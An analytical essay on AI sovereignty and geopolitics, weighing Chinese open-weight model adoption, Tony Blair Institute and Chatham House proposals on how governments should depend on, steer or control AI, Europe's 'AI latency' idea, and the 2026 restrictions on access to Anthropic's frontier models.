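Fedasiuk (2026), in *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks*, wrote that Chinese models' share of "global AI workloads" rose from 1 per cent in late 2024 to 30 per cent by the end of 2025. He gave no source for the figures, but they closely match those in a study of one company's customers.

That company, OpenRouter, lets developers send requests to hundreds of models through a single service. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) counted the tokens that passed through it. Chinese open-weight models' weekly share of those tokens was as low as 1.2 per cent in late 2024 and reached nearly 30 per cent in some weeks of 2025. They averaged 13 per cent over the year, while closed models from outside China averaged 70 per cent.

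If Fedasiuk's claim comes from this study, "global AI workloads" is the wrong description. OpenRouter's data leave out people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly, which makes Chinese models look more popular than they are. They also leave out most use inside China and all models that companies run on their own computers, which has the opposite effect. People who choose a service with hundreds of models are probably more willing than most to try new ones. The study is good evidence that Chinese models became much more popular with developers who use OpenRouter, but it doesn't measure their worldwide share.

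It also contains mixed evidence on whether adoption lasts. DeepSeek's models handled more than half of all open-weight traffic in late 2024, but a year later no single model had more than a quarter, and new models could gain many users within weeks. But Aubakirova and colleagues also found that some early users stayed with a model far longer than those who arrived later, apparently because it was the first to suit their needs, which suggests that being first has some value.

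The House committees' report of November 2026 shows how American companies use Chinese models. Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). These models assist in about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarise roughly 250,000 customer support cases and calls. The delivery company DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Both companies can easily buy the best American models, so their choices strongly support McBride's view that price and adaptability can matter more than a lead at the frontier.

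China's gain is less clear. Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had paid the Chinese developers nothing, so this use brings in none of the revenue that the Carnegie Endowment expects to fund further research. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the committees' chairmen compare the models to Huawei's network equipment and warn that removing them could take years and cost billions. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one model built into a larger system. That is a real burden, but replacing software on a company's own servers is much easier than rebuilding a telephone network.

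## AI sovereignty and the role of allies

McBride wants American allies to build on American AI, and he thinks the Diffusion Rule of January 2025 discouraged some of them. The rule put several NATO members, including Poland and Estonia, in its second tier. On the Just Security podcast a few weeks later, McBride said the United States had in effect told these allies that they were "second-class countries". He added that Eastern Europeans were telling him they should start looking at open-source AI, where China had the best models.

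He blamed the messaging more than the policy. He said Tier 2 allies could still get computing power and advanced models in practice. In his April 2025 article, republished by the R Street Institute, he criticized the policy more harshly, calling the restrictions on these allies "stringent". But he also attributed the backlash against American technology to poor communication, made worse by trade disputes.

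The allowance of about 50,000 H100s per country was probably more than most Eastern European countries would have bought by 2027, so McBride is likely right that the practical harm was small. Switching to Chinese models would not have avoided the rule, because those models also need chips. The reaction makes more sense as a loss of trust. Better messaging may not have prevented it, because the tiers ranked allies, and Poland would still have known that Germany could buy as many chips as it liked. McBride named no country that switched to Chinese models, and Washington dropped the rule before most of it took effect.

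### Sovereignty as agency and choice

By January 2026 McBride was advising the countries on the other side of this relationship. A Tony Blair Institute (TBI) paper by Hilda Barasa, PeiChin Tay, McBride, Alexander Iosad and Jakob Mökander treats AI sovereignty as a matter of "agency and choice". A state is sovereign in this sense if it can make deliberate decisions about how its country uses and governs AI, even if it does not own the technology.

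The authors' main reason is cost. The United States hosts about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing power, China 15 per cent and all other countries together about 10 per cent. Only 32 countries have data centres built for AI. Most governments could not afford to train a frontier model, and the authors think refusing foreign ones would leave a country poorer and weaker.

They describe a trade-off among control (authority over important systems), capability (access to the best technology) and coherence (regulation, industrial policy, spending and diplomacy that fit together), and say no state can maximise all three. Control and capability conflict because a government that insists on domestic suppliers will often get weaker models for its money. But they do not show why coherence should come at the expense of either, and their own examples suggest it can support both, since the UAE's centralised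 government helped it build at home and negotiate abroad.

A government can take one of three postures towards each layer of the AI stack, which runs from energy and chips to applications and regulation.

- **Control** means owning a system or having legal or operational command of it. Japan's investment in its FugakuNEXT supercomputer is an example.
- **Steer** means influencing systems that others own, through regulation, purchasing, partnerships and technical standards. This works only if suppliers care about the country's market or respect its institutions.
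- **Depend** means relying on foreign suppliers, which is often the quickest and cheapest way to get advanced AI.

The authors divide dependence into two kinds. In "maker" dependence, a government negotiates a share in developing the technology or has the supplier transfer knowledge, as Brazil does in its joint AI laboratories with China. In "taker" dependence, a government adopts a finished system that its staff cannot modify, audit or govern. Either government can lose access, but a maker would still have engineers who know how to build a replacement.

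### The UAE and Kenya

The UAE is one of six countries the paper examines. It is a favourable case for the paper's approach because it has money, energy and a government that can act quickly.

| Layer | The UAE's position | Posture this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | A large domestic supply, with capital to expand it | Control |
| Compute | A domestic cloud industry that needs foreign chips | Depend |
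| Data | National authority over how organisations handle data | Control |
| Models | Its own open-weight models, including Falcon, Jais and K2 Think, but foreign frontier models | Control and depend |
| Applications | State control of public services, with foreign partners elsewhere | Control and steer |
| Talent | A specialist AI university, supplemented by foreign expertise | Steer |
| Governance | A dedicated AI ministry, which works within American conditions on chips | Control and depend |

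The UAE manages its dependence through long-term agreements. In its AI partnership with Washington, it accepts American export controls and limits on cooperation with China in return for advanced computing power. The UAE also has less control over its models than the table suggests, because K2 Think's developers built the first version on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, an open-weight Chinese model.

Kenya has little computing power and few models of its own. It is trying to use its geothermal energy to attract investment, including a $1 billion data-centre campus planned by Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. The government keeps authority over data protection and public purchasing. The paper calls this negotiated dependence, but Kenya's bargaining position is much weaker than the UAE's. The planned campus relies on Microsoft and G42, and G42 itself needs American chips.

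### Britain's partnership with the United States

McBride had applied similar reasoning to Britain in September 2025, when President Trump's state visit produced a technology agreement between the two countries. In *With a new ‘tech special relationship’*, an opinion piece for the radio station LBC, he wrote that Britain controlled just 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power. The United States could supply infrastructure, nuclear energy expertise and money, while Britain had researchers, start-ups and a health service in which to apply AI. He thought Britain would fall further behind without such a deal, though he also called for reforms at home.

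TBI's figures for the computing power "controlled" by the United States and China are based on where it is located. An American company's data centre in Britain therefore adds to Britain's share, even though the company controls the machines. McBride's article does not discuss what Britain should do if Washington or an American supplier later withdrew access.

Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) reports that the agreement, which came with £150 billion of promised investment, may now be on hold. Britain and the United States have since disagreed over the taxation and regulation of American technology companies, including a British ban on social media for under-16s. The benefits were less secure than McBride's article suggested, though this does not show that he was wrong about them.

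### McBride's advice to Europe

In *Europe Has All It Needs to Become a Digital Superpower*, a January 2026 interview for the Munich technology conference DLD, McBride advised Europe to "ruthlessly prioritize" what it already does well. He mentioned the Dutch company ASML's chipmaking machines, German precision optics, and manufacturing, which he expects to matter more as companies put AI into robots. Other countries depend on these products, which gives Europe some influence over them. He warned against protectionism and suggested that small groups of willing countries act together when the whole European Union cannot agree.

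Europe would struggle to use this influence against Washington. Brookings, an American think tank, notes that US export rules also cover some chipmaking equipment that foreign companies make with American technology. The United States can therefore restrict some European exports, while Europe has no comparable power over American AI models.

In May 2026, Ward-Jackson and McBride argued in *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy* that Europe needs a fallback in case it loses access to frontier models. They call this "AI latency", after the position of countries such as Japan, which has no nuclear weapons but has the industry, expertise and plutonium to make them fairly quickly. They reject building a fully European set of digital technologies, which they say could cost $300 billion and take a decade. But they also think that relying only on adopting foreign AI would leave Europe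 without a fallback in a crisis.

Their plan starts with a small coalition of countries that already have some expertise in open-source AI. These countries would

1. run a permanent programme to adapt leading open-weight models and distil them into smaller ones;
2. invest in shared computing power and important datasets;
3. train people in every stage of building and running a model;
4. buy some open-source systems for government and practise switching between models;
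5. agree in advance what kind of disruption would trigger a rapid expansion.

The authors also say that Europe might build a "good enough" general-purpose model from scratch in a crisis, but this would take a lot of hardware. Running at a realistic speed, 10,000 H100 chips would need about 290 days for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, and 100,000 would need about 29. Adapting an existing model is much more plausible as an emergency measure.

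The comparison with nuclear weapons also has limits. Plutonium remains useful for decades, but a fallback model can become outdated within a year, so Europe would have to keep updating the model. Agreeing on a trigger would be difficult too. The proposal includes an equivalent of NATO's Article 5, under which members treat an attack on one as an attack on all. But American companies supply most of Europe's frontier AI, so the United States, NATO's most powerful member, is the most likely source of new restrictions.

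The Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source* (2026), the paper on middle powers that Ward-Jackson led, advises governments to adapt existing open models rather than spend public money on national ones that soon fall behind. Ukraine, for example, is training Google's open-weight Gemma further for its own use. The paper also recommends public datasets, shared tests and purchasing rules that make it easier to change suppliers.

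However, the paper says open models do not guarantee sovereignty. A country may adopt the foreign cloud service or chips that come with a model, as could happen in South Africa, where Huawei has marketed DeepSeek as part of its cloud service. It may also build so many applications around one family of models that switching becomes expensive. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) similarly considers foreign open models much better than foreign closed ones for these countries, but still a form of dependence.

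China could also stop publishing its best models. Beijing has announced draft export controls that may signal a move away from open weights, according to *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, a commentary by Vivek Chilukuri for CNAS. European governments could keep using the models they had already downloaded, but this fallback would gradually become outdated. Chinese companies were still publishing open models in November 2026, when Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

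### How secure is negotiated access?

The January TBI paper recommends that governments sign multi-year agreements with AI companies rather than rely on goodwill. These agreements should cover guaranteed computing power, stable prices, audit rights and emergency access, and include clauses against interruption. Neighbouring countries could negotiate together for better terms, and each government should have enough computing power at home to run essential services. The authors thanked staff at Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic for their advice, and these companies stand to gain if governments buy access to AI instead of building their own.

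In 2026 governments and companies restricted access in ways that such contracts could not easily prevent. In April, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners and refused to release it publicly until the company had safeguards against the most dangerous uses, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Governments outside that group could not use the model to examine their own systems, even close American allies that already paid for other Anthropic products.

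Washington then became involved in deciding who could have such models. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) described European frustration in July at having to wait for American decisions. *Trump puts allies on notice* (Axios, 2026) reported that the European Commission was still negotiating with Anthropic for access to Mythos that month, but could use OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. Even a market as large as the European Union had not yet secured the model it wanted, though having a second supplier made the delay less serious.

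The clearest test came in June, when a US export-control order barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone to make sure it complied, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company said the government had given no specific details of its security concern and appeared to be reacting to a narrow way of bypassing Fable's safeguards.

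A contract clause against interruption would probably not have helped, because a company cannot promise a customer that it will disobey its own government. Only an agreement with Washington could limit such orders, but even the UAE, which has an AI partnership with the United States, was dissatisfied. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, told Axios that trusted partners should take part in setting controls, "rather than having something that gets imposed".

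The shutdown was also limited, because Anthropic's other models and its competitors' products remained available and the government lifted the order on 30 June. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, adds that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first. A ministry with a tested second model could have kept working through the 18 days without Fable, while one that had built an important service around Fable alone would have been in trouble. Ward-Jackson and McBride's proposal that governments practise switching models would have helped, but training a new model would have taken too long.

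Some future AI models may never go on sale. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported in November that many staff at the two companies doubt their strongest models can be released safely. Some are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, though neither company has adopted this as a policy. If they did, governments could not negotiate normal commercial access to the best AI at any price. American businesses would be excluded too, so other countries would fall behind the AI companies more than behind the American economy.

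Negotiated access still has value despite these cases. Most customers kept most of their AI services throughout 2026, and few countries could have built anything better. The cases show that access to the newest models is the least secure kind, although the TBI paper gives governments the task of securing it.

### Ownership and coalitions

In *What does AI sovereignty for the UK involve?*, Turobov (2025) makes a stronger case for ownership. Writing for the Bennett School of Public Policy at Cambridge, he argues that a government that can use AI only on one supplier's terms has merely "rented access". He says control over data and infrastructure would let Britain audit the systems used in welfare offices and hospitals, keep sensitive data under British law and change suppliers. It would also give Britain more influence over international standards and let its own companies build on shared systems.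 He wants the government to reserve a growing share of its non-defence AI purchases for British companies.

Eight months before the June shutdown, Turobov correctly warned that Washington could cut off American models by executive action. But ownership would not solve every problem he describes. Even with a British data centre, officials would not have access to the weights of a closed American model, so they would still need the supplier's permission for a full audit. Britain would also need foreign chips to expand or replace its equipment, though chips already in the country, with an open-weight model installed, would keep working after a ban on new sales.

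A basic fallback of this kind need not be large. Suppose 500,000 officials each asked a 70-billion-parameter model for 100 answers a day, at 1,000 tokens an answer. By the rule of thumb for inference, this would keep about 200 H100s running around the clock. Allowing for peak hours and less efficient use, the government might need 1,000. If officials instead used AI agents that produced 100 times as many tokens, the government would need 100,000. Many countries can therefore afford enough domestic computing power for simple essential services, but providing a full replacement for the most demanding uses would be much harder.

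Chatham House takes a similar position on Britain. It recommends that Britain have enough domestic computing power for critical inference, with any surplus going to start-ups, universities and technology shared with other middle powers. It says Britain should build much of the rest in coalitions. NATO members, for instance, could agree on compatible cloud systems and buy them together, which would make each country less dependent on one supplier. Turobov also favours a coalition, in which members such as Canada, Japan and South Korea would recognise each other's safety assessments.

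Coalitions would let governments share the cost, but they have to agree before a crisis. According to Brookings, France at first opposed the European Union's entry into Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure supply chains for AI. The EU joined in late June 2026, while the United States was still restricting European access to frontier models. Joining may make supplies of chips and minerals more reliable, but it did not give Europe a say over the models.

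### Advice to Washington and advice to its allies

McBride's advice to the United States partly conflicts with his advice to its allies. In early 2025 he urged Washington to get other countries' economies working with American AI. Since joining TBI, he has advised other governments to keep alternatives ready.

The two positions are compatible up to a point. A government with a working fallback takes less risk in signing a contract with an American company, so it may be more willing to sign one. McBride also saw lack of trust as the problem in Eastern Europe after the Diffusion Rule. Reiners (2026) writes in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* that the June shutdown increased Europe's appetite for AI sovereignty. European governments might have reacted more calmly if they had already tested a replacement.

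The conflict is over how much power the United States would gain from widespread adoption of its technology. TBI recommends systems that let a government move its data and models to another supplier without rebuilding everything. If many countries followed this advice, American companies could still win customers by offering better products, but neither they nor Washington could easily pressure those customers. American technology would then lose some of its lasting influence over other countries' standards and values, and that influence was one of McBride's main reasons for promoting the technology.

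McBride does not say how much dependence Washington should aim for. His criticism of the Diffusion Rule suggests that he wants allies to choose American AI because they trust it. AI latency would protect them if that trust proved misplaced. But the case for latency implies that European democracies need protection from a democratic supplier, a risk McBride does not account for when he divides the world into democratic and authoritarian technology.
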